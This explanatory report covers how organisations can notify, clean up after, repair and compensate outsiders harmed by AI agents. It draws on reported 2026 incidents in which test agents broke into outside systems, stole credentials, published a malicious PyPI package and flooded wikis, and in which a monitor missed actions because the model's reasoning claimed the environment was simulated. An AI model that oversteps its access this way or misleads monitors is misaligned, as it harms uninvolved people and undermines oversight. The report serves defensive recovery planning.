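# Recovery planning when an AI agent's actions harm people outside the organisation that runs it

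## What does recovery mean when the harm is on someone else's machines?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an online account. Companies use agents to write software and do routine office work, and AI laboratories run many of them to train and test new models. An agent connected to the internet can also act on computers whose owners never dealt with the organisation running it. It can enter their systems, publish code that they install, or fill a shared website with posts. Recovery planning means deciding in advance how the organisation will find and notify the people harmed, help them repair the damage and take responsibility for the cost.

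Recovering from this kind of harm became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within ten days of each other that agents in their security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In this report, the responsible organisation is the one that was running the agent when it acted, whether in testing or in service. An affected party is a person or organisation outside it whose systems, data or work the agent's action reached.

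### Why switching the agent off ends only future actions

An agent's model only produces text. The software around it runs some of that text as a command on a computer and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next command. The computer is often temporary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out actions such as editing a presentation. A transcript is the stored record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, commands and results.

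The operator can easily undo effects that stay inside the sandbox by deleting the virtual computer. An action is committed once it has taken effect outside the agent's own environment, so that stopping the agent does not cancel it. An email, for example, is committed as soon as the recipient's server has it. Switching the agent off prevents further commands, but software that other computers have already downloaded keeps running, and any account the agent opened stays open.

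Some committed actions have an irrevocable effect, which no later action can reverse. A copied credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) is the standard example, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. A compensating action can still offset the earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. For example, the owner can rotate the credential by replacing it and cancelling the old one, so the stolen copy still exists but no longer gives access.

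### The ordinary incident response cycle

Security teams already have a standard procedure for intrusions. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025; SP 800-61 Revision 3) sets it out for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guides many organisations outside government also follow. The guide treats governance, risk assessment and protection as preparation, and divides the response itself into three functions: detect, respond and recover.

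To detect an incident, staff monitor systems for signs of attack, analyse those signs, and declare an incident when they meet criteria the organisation set beforehand. To respond, staff establish what happened and which systems it involved, inform the people who need to know, and limit the damage through containment and eradication. Containment stops the incident from spreading. Eradication then removes the attacker's footholds, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weaknesses that let the attacker in. To recover, staff restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, change passwords, and check that everything works normally before they declare the incident over. The functions overlap, and recovery can begin before the response ends. When NIST published its 2012 edition, most incidents were narrow and teams usually finished within a day or two. Nelson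 and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

Most of these steps assume that the responder owns the damaged systems, or at least has a contract with whoever runs them. The recommendation on eradication is to identify all affected hosts and services "within the organization". Restoring a server from backup requires control of both the server and the backup, and the organisation responsible for the harm has neither when the server belongs to a stranger. The guide allows outside firms, such as an internet or cloud provider, to contain and eradicate an incident on the organisation's behalf, but in that case the owner of the machines gives permission.

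In the guide, Nelson and colleagues recommend a channel through which third parties can report problems. Their example, someone claiming that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs, fits an agent incident well. They also recommend arranging in advance how to coordinate with affected parties, and notifying third parties as regulation, law and contracts require. An organisation that follows the guide will therefore be able to hear from outsiders and inform them, but it will have much less guidance on repairing something that belongs to someone else. If the person harmed never dealt with the organisation, there is also no contract to consult.

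Another gap comes at the start of the cycle, because nothing happens until someone declares an incident. Nelson and colleagues define an incident broadly, as any occurrence that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, whoever owns the information. Their definition also covers breaches of acceptable use policies. Thousands of unwanted edits to a public website would plausibly qualify. Yet SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI used a conventional incident response process for its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, but handled their mass editing of a wiki as a research question about misalignment (the tendency of a model to act against its developers' intentions). OpenAI said that this had been its historical practice and that misalignment had since begun to cause new kinds of real-world impact. The classification matters to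 people outside the organisation because a research finding goes into a publication, and nobody is responsible for contacting the website's owner.

### Knowledge on one side, machines on the other

In an ordinary intrusion, only the attacker knows exactly what happened, and the attacker has no intention of helping. Recovery ought to be easier after an agent incident, because the responsible organisation has the transcript and may well be willing to share what it contains. A good transcript shows which addresses the agent contacted, which credentials it used and what came back, but not what happened after the run ended or whether the affected party has a usable backup. The affected party has the computer and its logs, and knows what the data is for, but may not know that anything happened.

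Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions that the company found by searching its own records. The earliest dated from April, and when Anthropic made contact in late July, the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion on its platform and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A recovery plan therefore has to work whether the first evidence is a transcript that doesn't identify the victim or an intrusion whose source is unknown. Scoping, which means establishing which systems and people an incident reached, usually needs evidence from both sides.

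Using contractors can spread the relevant knowledge across more organisations. Anthropic's three incidents involved a test environment from an outside firm, Irregular, and neither company knew that the machines in it had live internet access.

### Four ways an action reaches outsiders

The most familiar way for an agent to harm outsiders is by entering their systems. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model extracted credentials from a real company whose web domain matched the name of the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In this case, the transcript is more or less enough to identify the victim, and the remaining difficulty is working out whose information the agent saw.

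An agent can also publish something that outsiders download. Another Claude model put a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry from which computers download and install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. The agent did not choose those systems, and Anthropic noted that it did not know one of the affected companies existed. The responsible organisation therefore starts recovery knowing which package caused the harm but not whom it affected.

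An AI agent can write to a shared service without breaking into it. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that researchers had attributed more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki to AI agents, leaving the site's moderators to delete the pages. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described close to 30 agent edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Neither site resembles the organisations that people write incident response guides for. The second article also reported that agents had requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. A public statistics page displayed the requests, so the agents' queries and one user's access key ended up in a log that anyone could read. These page requests alone affected both the university and the owner of the key.

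The fourth route is through an account whose owner has left its credentials exposed. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) listed four such accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one to relay outgoing traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. When an account is used as a relay, the target's logs may point to it, so the account holder could be accused of hacking before learning that an agent was involved.

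These routes can combine in one incident, leaving the responsible organisation to deal with several kinds of affected party at once. A company with its own security team mainly needs technical detail, while the owner of an exposed account may first need someone to explain what happened.

### The four tasks of recovery

After containing its agent, the responsible organisation owes outsiders notification, cleanup, remediation and compensation. These tasks serve different purposes, and finishing one does not mean the others are finished.

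Notification means telling an affected party directly, so that the owner of the machines can check for damage, protect other people who depend on the system and decide what help to accept. A blog post is not enough, because the operator of a small website may never read an AI laboratory's announcements. Nelson and colleagues also treat notification and public communication as separate activities. A useful notice contains indicators, which are traces such as file hashes, addresses and account names that the recipient can search for in its own records.

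Cleanup removes the files, accounts, packages and posts that the agent left behind. This prevents them from doing more harm and makes people's websites and servers usable again. Who can remove them depends on where they are. The responsible organisation can delete an account that its agent registered, if it still has the login, but it needs the owner's permission to remove a file from someone else's server, unless the owner removes it themselves.

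Remediation repairs the damage and closes the route the agent used to cause it. Cleanup alone doesn't close that route, though it is easily mistaken for remediation. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents got in through weak passwords, an exposed debugging page and other basic faults, and deleting every file they created would leave those faults in place for the next intruder. The responsible organisation also has a part in remediation, because it must close whatever path let its agent out. NIST's "eradication" covers both removal and repair, which makes sense when one team does both on its own network. When two organisations are involved, it helps to know which job each has taken on.

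Compensation covers the cost of the repair and losses that repair can't undo, such as staff hours, lost business or the consequences of a leaked secret. An affected party can have these losses even after its system is fully restored. A compensating action is a technical step, such as rotating a stolen key. Paying for the time an engineer spent rotating that key would be compensation.

### What laboratory incidents mean for an ordinary company

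Most documented cases come from AI laboratories' own training and tests, and in the best-documented ones the laboratory had deliberately reduced its safeguards. OpenAI ran the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic also left out its usual classifiers and monitoring, although its models kept their safety training. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* also ties the notices OpenAI had sent by 26 September, including those to four Australian government bodies, to training and testing. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety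 agreement with four firms* covers a lawsuit in which California alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

A company that deploys a released model cannot estimate its own risk from these numbers. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Both companies have an interest in concluding that their public products are safer, and OpenAI's figure is a ratio from a single evaluation, so a customer cannot use it to work out how often anything goes wrong. Still, the claim is believable, and break-ins on the scale of the Hugging Face incident are probably much rarer in ordinary use.

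Other features of ordinary use make it easier for an agent to affect outsiders. A laboratory's test agent is supposed to be isolated, whereas a company's agent often needs live accounts and an internet connection to do its work. The actions it carries out are likely to be less dramatic than a break-in, such as sending a wrong message or making unwanted changes to a shared document, but they can reach outsiders without the agent getting past any control. Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, warns businesses not to treat nominally read-only access as a complete security boundary and advises them to log what their agents do, advice that the Vanderbilt log supports.

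The safeguards also make no difference to recovery once an action has got past them. A company then faces the same four tasks as a laboratory, usually with fewer people and worse records. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), an alert on legal and security practice, cautions that conventional plans may not fully address such incidents and that liability may fall on the organisation that developed or deployed the agent. It advises preserving agent logs, records of tool use, prompt histories and messages between agents. A company that rents its agent from a vendor may not hold all of these records. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with service providers define each side's responsibilities, including how they share information. For an agent, the contract would have to cover who keeps the transcript, for how long, and how quickly the company can get it when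 someone outside the company complains.

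## What can still be undone after the code has run?

The responsible organisation can use the transcript to list the actions its agent took. It then has to work out which effects can still be reversed, since that determines what help it can offer. Effects fall into three classes. A reversible effect can be cancelled completely, restoring the exact earlier state. A compensable effect cannot be reversed, but a compensating action can offset it. An irrevocable effect remains whatever anyone does.

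### Sorting effects by what has happened since

The class usually depends on whether anyone still controls the thing the agent changed, whether anyone knows who has read or copied it, and whether anyone has acted on it since.

If an agent adds a page of false information to a wiki and the server's logs show that nobody opened it, the effect is reversible, because the moderators control the page and can delete it with nothing left over. If forty people read the page and two of them followed its advice, the effect is compensable. Deleting the page still helps, but the moderators also need to post a correction and perhaps contact the two readers. Copying matters most when the harm lies in somebody having the information. One untraced copy of a medical record makes the leak irrevocable, whereas a few surviving copies of the wiki page matter little. If nobody can establish who controls the information,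 or whether anyone has read, acted on or copied it, the safe course is to assume the worse answer.

A single intrusion can have effects in different classes. In a September 2026 assessment of its incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, which mistook a real company for its test target, had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company can reverse the deletion if it has a recent backup and nothing has since depended on the missing records. The download is harder to classify. The copies presumably ended up in Anthropic's test environment and transcripts, which Anthropic can search and delete, but the company would have to take Anthropic's word for that.

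Reversible effects can also become irreversible while people are still investigating. For example, publishing a software package is reversible only until someone outside the organisation installs it, so a short delay can matter a great deal.

### Compensating steps in a database

Database engineers faced a milder version of this problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. While a transaction is running, the system keeps the old values so it can restore them, and it usually locks the records involved so nobody else can change them. This works well for short jobs, but a job that takes hours keeps others waiting, and if it fails near the end, the system discards all the work.

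Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job, which they called a saga, into a sequence of short transactions. Each one commits and releases its records straight away. The system can then no longer put the old values back, because other people may have used the records in the meantime. Instead, the programmer supplies a compensating step for each step. If the steps are T1 to Tn and the compensating steps are C1, C2 and so on, the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

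- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything succeeds
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the job has to stop after step j

In the simplest version the compensating steps only go up to Cn−1, because the whole job is finished once Tn has committed.

Garcia-Molina and Salem's example is an airline booking. A customer wants seats on three flights, and the third booking fails. The system cancels the second seat and then the first. To cancel a seat, it must subtract one from the flight's current number of reservations, not restore the earlier number. Say the flight had 40 reservations, the customer's made it 41, and three other people then booked. The count is now 44, so cancelling should leave 43. Restoring 40 would erase the other three people's bookings from the count.

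Cleaning up after an agent can easily erase other people's work. Restoring a wiki from last week's backup, for example, removes the agent's edits along with a week of everyone else's. When other people have kept using a system, it is often better to offset the agent's changes one by one, even though this takes longer.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested compensating for a letter by sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. They conceded that a transaction that fires a missile may have no compensating step. Compensating steps can also fail, for instance because of a bug or a missing file, which leaves the system stuck. For these cases, they suggested that the programmer supply a second version of the step that works differently, or that a person repair the failed step by hand. They also described forward recovery, in which the system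 resumes from a saved point and finishes the job, so it has nothing to compensate for. Forward recovery suits an interrupted interest calculation, but it doesn't help when the completed step was itself the harm.

### Why the scheme breaks on a stranger's machine

A saga runs in a system that logs every step, holds the code for every compensating step, and is allowed to run that code wherever the original step ran. When an agent's actions affect outsiders, all three conditions may be unmet.

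Suppose an agent publishes a package and a stranger installs it. The publisher can compensate for the publication by withdrawing the package. But the stranger ran the installation on their own computer, and the agent's log may not record it. Nobody wrote a compensating step for the installation in advance, because nobody knew which computer would be involved or what would be on it. Even with a suitable cleanup script, the responsible organisation would need access to run it, and who may remove code from other people's systems is a separate legal question.

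Garcia-Molina and Salem's rules would not undo the installation in any case. They let other transactions see a saga's intermediate results, and if two steps run in parallel and one reads data that the other wrote, the system can compensate for the step that wrote the data without first compensating for the step that read it. This is sensible in an airline database, where seeing a reservation that is later cancelled does little harm. But malicious code does its harm when someone else's computer reads and runs it.

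### The package on PyPI

The best-documented example is the package that Claude Mythos 5 put on PyPI. Anthropic had given the model a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the player breaks into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Inside the exercise, the model found instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish malicious code under the package's name and wait for the target to install it.

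Anthropic reported in September that the run took about 1,880 actions, and that the model spent most of them trying to get the accounts it needed. It published the package at around action 1,400 and put up three versions in all. In the newsletter *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) credited Boyd, who had posted in an online group about AI agents' activity, with identifying the package as "mlflow-ui".

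Fifteen outside machines installed the malicious package. Its code looked for credentials on each machine and sent what it found to a collection point that the model had set up. One machine was a security company's scanner, and the model used the access credentials taken from it to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it went up. The run ended because the model's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package, not because of the removal or a human decision.

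In July, Anthropic described the 15 as real systems, one of them a scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. If so, most of the damage was small, because a vendor can delete a sandbox and start a new one. This conclusion benefits Anthropic, but it is plausible because few others would install an unknown package within an hour of its release. The serious harm came from one scanner that had a working credential within reach of the code it was testing.

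Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the July disclosure, pointed out that the 15 systems fetched the package in the ordinary course of their work. The intrusion went through the scanner while it was operating normally.

### What removal achieved and what it left

Removal was worthwhile because it stopped new installations from PyPI. Anthropic credited PyPI's automatic security systems with the removal, while Hakan wrote a story for the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* about a man from Vienna who stopped the software. The two accounts may well be compatible, because PyPI has a pool of trusted reporters whose reports can trigger an automatic quarantine.

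Removal changed nothing on the 15 machines, because the code had already run and deleting a file from a registry doesn't uninstall it elsewhere. Copies can also survive in the local caches where installation tools keep recent downloads, and in mirrors, the private copies of the registry that many companies run, and be installed from there. PyPI marks quarantined projects in the data it serves to installers and mirrors so that they can warn their users. The mark helps only if the receiving software checks for it, and it doesn't delete stored copies.

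Removing the package also did not affect the stolen credentials, which gave access to the security company's systems and which PyPI could not revoke. It could not close a connection the model had opened to the database with those credentials. The company would have to end that access itself and look for anything the model had created or changed while inside.

### How much would faster removal have helped?

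Nobody has published the times at which the 15 machines installed the package, so this illustration assumes the installations were spread evenly over 60 minutes. Removing the package at 20 minutes would have left 5 affected systems, and removing it at 40 minutes would have left 10, but removal would not have repaired any of them. If the scanner that leaked its credentials was equally likely to be any of the 15, removal at 20 minutes would have cut the chance of the theft to one in three, but a theft before then would have been just as bad. These figures probably overstate the benefit of early removal, because scanners that look for new packages tend to find them early.

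The number of victims depends far more on speed when the package is popular. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers two attacks in which outsiders put credential-stealing code into new releases of two widely used packages, litellm and telnyx. The malicious litellm releases were up for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour and 12 minutes later. If the downloads were evenly spread, a quarantine half an hour sooner would have prevented more than 23,000 of them. For telnyx the exposure lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though the quarantine was automatic. People carried out these attacks, but an agent that obtained a maintainer's publishing token could cause harm on the same scale.

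PyPI recommends that developers set their installation tools to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. A machine with that setting would not have installed the package that Claude published. But the responsible organisation cannot impose the setting on strangers, and a scanner that examines new packages cannot use it.

A thief can use a stolen credential until its owner replaces it, even if the registry has already removed the malicious package. If someone steals a key ten minutes after publication and its owner replaces it five days later, the thief has almost five days to use it, whether the registry took down the package after 20 minutes or after 60. The litellm attack began with a publishing token that an earlier compromise had exposed. PyPI warns that its ordinary tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one much later even if the owner never noticed the theft. It recommends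 an alternative that issues short-lived tokens for each release, which don't need to be replaced manually.

The length of this period in the Claude case is unknown. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not disclose the date, only that the earliest of its incidents went back to April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and sent its first notices on 27 July. If the security company learned of the theft from a notice that day, and had not already replaced the credential for another reason, the credential stayed usable for between four days and nearly four months. By comparison, the package was available for less than an hour. The danger from the credential's longer exposure depends on whether anyone else could read the collection point, which is one of the facts the security company would most need to know.

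### Research on undo for agents

Researchers have tried to build the ability to undo actions into the software that runs agents. An early proposal, *GoEX* (2024), suggested that people review an agent's actions afterwards instead of approving each command beforehand. To make this possible, it combined an undo function with "damage confinement", meaning limits on how much harm an action can do before somebody reviews it. The paper offered a vision and open research questions more than a tested product. Reviewing actions afterwards suits a message in a company's own chat system, which an administrator can delete, but it works badly for anything that someone outside the company may read or run before the review.

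SagaLLM later applied the saga more directly by attaching a compensation handler to an agent's steps, so that the software can offset a completed step when a later one fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) takes up the same idea but criticises SagaLLM for relying on a prompted language model to find the compensating operation for each tool. The model can invent an operation or choose the wrong one, after something has already gone wrong. RAC's evaluation also shows that compensation is hard to test, since at least one benchmark contained only read-only queries, which have no side effects to compensate for.

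Several systems from 2026 hold back external effects until the end of a task. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Atomix* that most agent software treats an action as settled as soon as the tool returns a result. If the task then fails, or two agents have worked on the same thing, some effects have already reached the outside world. Atomix records what each step reads and changes, and commits a group of steps only once no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Until then, it holds back irreversible effects. If the task fails, it discards whatever it has not released and compensates for reversible external effects "where possible". In tests with injected faults, Atomix recovered more cleanly and prevented the early release of irreversible actions, provided that someone had classified them correctly. It added microseconds of overhead, a negligible amount compared with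 the time a tool takes to run.

Classifying effects correctly is hard. Uploading a package looks reversible to the publisher, who can delete the release. A developer could reasonably have labelled it reversible, and Atomix would then have let the upload through, relying on deletion to undo it. The label has to reflect what strangers may do with an effect, as well as whether the tool offers a way to undo it.

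*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one unit. It keeps local changes reversible, holds back external effects, and tracks which results led to which later actions, then checks the complete flow before releasing anything. This can catch steps that look harmless individually but are harmful together, such as reading a password file and then sending a message. Once an effect has been released, the affected party is no better off than with any other agent.

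*Agentic Transaction* (2026) formally defines a run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of the context the model sees, the action it takes and the feedback it gets from the environment. The run commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects until no invalid ones remain. An installation on a stranger's computer appears in this record only if that computer sends something back. The definition also assumes that every effect can be rolled back or compensated for, but neither is fully possible once a secret has been copied.

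Any system that holds actions back for approval also depends on its check catching the harmful ones. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning said the environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The test covered only one monitor and one incident, but it suggests that an approval check should focus on what the agent is about to do and give little weight to its stated reasons.

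The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) classified 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, about 6%. According to the survey, external effects often have "no literal undo" because the agent does not own the thing it changed. None of the works measured whether a system could undo a tool's side effects after the agent's permission had lapsed. Recovery usually happens under that condition, since people normally cancel an agent's access as soon as they discover the harm. The survey also warns that an agent restarted after a failure may repeat its actions, for example by sending a payment twice, which is a good reason not to rerun the original task as part of the cleanup.

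One of its recommendations, that every external effect should link back to the records that led to it, would help even where an action can't be undone. If an organisation later finds that a record was wrong, it can list the effects that followed from that record. That list would be a good starting point for recovery when an agent has acted on a mistaken belief about its target.

### Recovery from an irrevocable effect

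When an effect is irrevocable, nobody can restore the earlier state. Recovery can instead be considered complete once the parties have ended any continuing access, made anything stolen useless, repaired what they can, and stated what damage remains.

Ending access takes more than stopping the agent. In the PyPI case, it would mean closing any sessions the model had opened in the security company's database, removing any accounts it had created there, and shutting down the collection point. Some systems leave existing sessions open after a password changes, so the database's owner has to check that rotating credentials has closed them.

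Rotating credentials makes stolen ones useless, provided the rotation covers every credential the code could have read, including those nobody has seen the agent use. Personal data such as a customer's medical history can't be replaced, so the most anyone can do is delete the known copies and help the people concerned watch for misuse.

Repair covers whatever can still be reversed or compensated for, such as rebuilding a scanner or restoring deleted records. It can begin before anyone has established what happened to the stolen data. The registry can remove a package while the security company rotates its keys, and delaying either would add to the harm, so these repairs shouldn't follow the order of a saga, which undoes its steps one at a time in reverse.

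The final statement should tell the affected party what the agent copied, where copies may still exist, how long the exposure lasted, and what remains unknown. It will probably need correcting. Anthropic first wrote in September that the package had been up for about 90 minutes and that another of its models had penetrated several neighbouring systems. On 10 September, it changed the time to less than an hour and the number of systems to one. An affected party may have based decisions on the earlier figures, so the responsible organisation should date each version and send corrections directly to everyone who received the first.

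## How does an organisation find everyone its agent reached?

An organisation can only help the people it has identified. After an ordinary break-in, the owner of a network can list the machines on it and check each one. An agent with internet access could have contacted almost anyone, so the organisation has to start with records of what the agent did and use them to identify the people it reached.

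### From transcripts to a list of owners

Staff first stop the agent's runs, since an agent still running may reach more people. They can easily miss some runs. OpenAI blocked the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and three days later staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research models concerned. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

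Staff then copy the transcripts, the network logs and anything the agent stored elsewhere. Cleanup can conflict with this, because a stolen file in a public folder does more harm the longer it stays there. When OpenAI's responders removed the files that agents had put in an outside storage account, they kept copies, which contained the evidence that identified the victim.

Staff use these records to list every outside address the agent contacted, every account it used or opened, and every artefact it left behind, such as a file, package or post. A transcript may not give all the addresses, because one command can start a program that contacts thousands of machines, and the transcript may show only the command and a summary of the results. Network logs record the connections, but staff also need to know which run made each one. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared a single credential for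 the internal store they downloaded software from, which presumably made it harder to work out which run had done what.

The organisation next has to match each entry to an owner. An internet address often identifies only a cloud company. That company rents the machine to a customer, who may hold data for other people. In July, one of the agents' targets was a customer's application hosted on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform. Usually only the provider knows who the customer is, so the responsible organisation has to ask it for the customer's name or for help passing on a message.

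Each entry on the list of people and systems the agent reached can lead to others. A stolen password leads to the systems it opens, and a copied database leads to the people whose details are in it. Staff therefore have to go through the list repeatedly until they find nobody new or run out of records.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took public responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have had internet access. By the next day it had identified six runs in which a model broke into real systems, in three incidents, the earliest from April. In four of the runs, the model entered the same company, whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. In another it published the PyPI package, and in the sixth it broke into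 a company it had found by scanning outside systems.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random tenth of the transcripts would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and about one chance in 300 of including a run from every incident. Sampling can show how often something happens, but finding everyone affected requires searching every transcript. No team could read that many in two days, so software must have done most of the searching, and the result depends on what Anthropic set it to look for.

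Anthropic reviewed only its cybersecurity tests, which was a sensible place to begin because the model's task in those tests is to attack something. But Zahn reported that OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites during research tasks, including one on public spending on medicines for skin conditions. A review limited to security tests could easily miss cases like that.

Some of the relevant records may also belong to a supplier. Irregular, the firm whose environment Anthropic was using, investigated a separate incident in which an OpenAI model got into an outside website from one of its tests. OpenAI said that Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's own data, but that the audit was still under way. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes a case in which a Meta model broke into another company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta blamed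 a misconfiguration by Irregular.

If several laboratories use the same faulty test environment, each has transcripts of only its own runs. The environment's supplier is best placed to search all the runs, and should warn every customer as soon as one customer finds a problem. The supplier also has a reputation to protect, so customers should ask for the underlying logs as well as its conclusions.

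### Nine thousand scanned, one compromised

Who counts as affected is not always obvious. In Anthropic's third incident, an internal test model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped late in the run, when it found evidence that the target was real: the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic counted one affected organisation, although the model had scanned thousands of other targets.

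Scanning means sending a computer small requests to learn which services respond. Public servers get these requests all the time, from researchers as well as criminals, so telling 9,000 owners about one more scan would mostly waste their time. But the model may have gone beyond scanning on some of the other machines, for example by trying a password. In its July account, Anthropic does not say how many of them the model tried to enter.

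OpenAI's rule, as Zahn describes it, is to notify an organisation when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. The rule does not cover a plain scan or, read strictly, a failed break-in. Both parts of the rule may matter for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), the foundation believes that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosted, and that they sent traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Requests from several hundred agents can slow a site down even when each agent's requests would be harmless alone, so staff need to add up the traffic to each recipient across all runs.

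The organisation could reasonably keep all 9,000 targets on the list and sort them by what the agent did. Machines that only answered a scan need no further work unless new evidence turns up. If the agent tried a password or attempted a break-in, someone should check whether the attempt succeeded. If it entered, changed or slowed a system, the owner is clearly an affected party. Software has to do the first sort, because a person spending ten minutes on each entry would need 1,500 hours.

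### People the agent never contacted

A direct target is someone whose system the agent contacted, so that system's address should appear in the transcript or the network log. A downstream installer downloads something the agent published, without connecting to the agent's own machine. The 15 systems that ran the PyPI package were downstream installers. The transcript shows the upload, but the responsible organisation may need other people's records to find out who installed the package.

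The registry can log each download, and the collection point can log each machine that sends something, but the two totals may differ. A download doesn't prove that anyone ran the code, and a company's private mirror may download a package once and pass it to many machines. The collection point has no record of a machine where the code ran but a firewall blocked the outgoing connection. If the registry recorded 40 downloads and the collection point recorded 15 machines, staff would still have to explain the difference. Anthropic gave the figure of 15 in July without explaining how it had counted.

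Both logs also tend to contain addresses rather than names, and the registry may be unwilling or unable to share its users' addresses. But if the organisation gives the registry the indicators, as Anthropic did with PyPI's team, the registry can search its own logs and contact people itself.

An agent can also affect people whose data it handles. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI had found the images, but Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reported that the company could not match them to the accounts they came from because it had anonymised the data. OpenAI therefore could not notify those users individually.

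This problem may have no good solution. Keeping a key that reverses the anonymisation would help the few users whose images leak, but it would create a new privacy risk for every user. People who appear in an image but never used ChatGPT would be even harder to find.

### One break-in, two investigations

OpenAI's agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

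On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing at the time connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI later concluded that it had played no part. But while investigating it, responders found a file that led them to an outside storage platform, which the technical report calls Organization 1. Agents had been using one customer's account there as a staging area for tools and stolen credentials.

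Some of the preserved files contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own incident response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Shared credentials alone could be a coincidence, since two intruders can find the same exposed keys, but together with the server name and storage account they leave very little doubt that both companies were investigating the same intruder.

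The companies connected the two investigations four days after the public disclosure, and luck played a large part. The alert concerned something else, and OpenAI got in touch so that Hugging Face could replace its credentials. When a laboratory learns of an unexplained intrusion, it should check whether its own agents were running at the time, as well as whether its data was exposed. It can do this without the victim's help by searching its network logs for the victim's addresses.

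The incident also affected people with accounts on various services. The storage account's credential was already public, and agents used the account from 9 to 13 July. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. OpenAI's July count of four accounts on other services leaves out these Hugging Face users, who also needed to know that an agent had found their credentials.

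These people need to know which dates to search in their own logs. OpenAI's report puts the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, but California's complaint, as described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), alleges 17,600 actions against the platform between 9 and 16 July. The two periods may cover different activity. Until someone settles the question, an affected party should search the longer period.

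### Earlier signals that stayed internal

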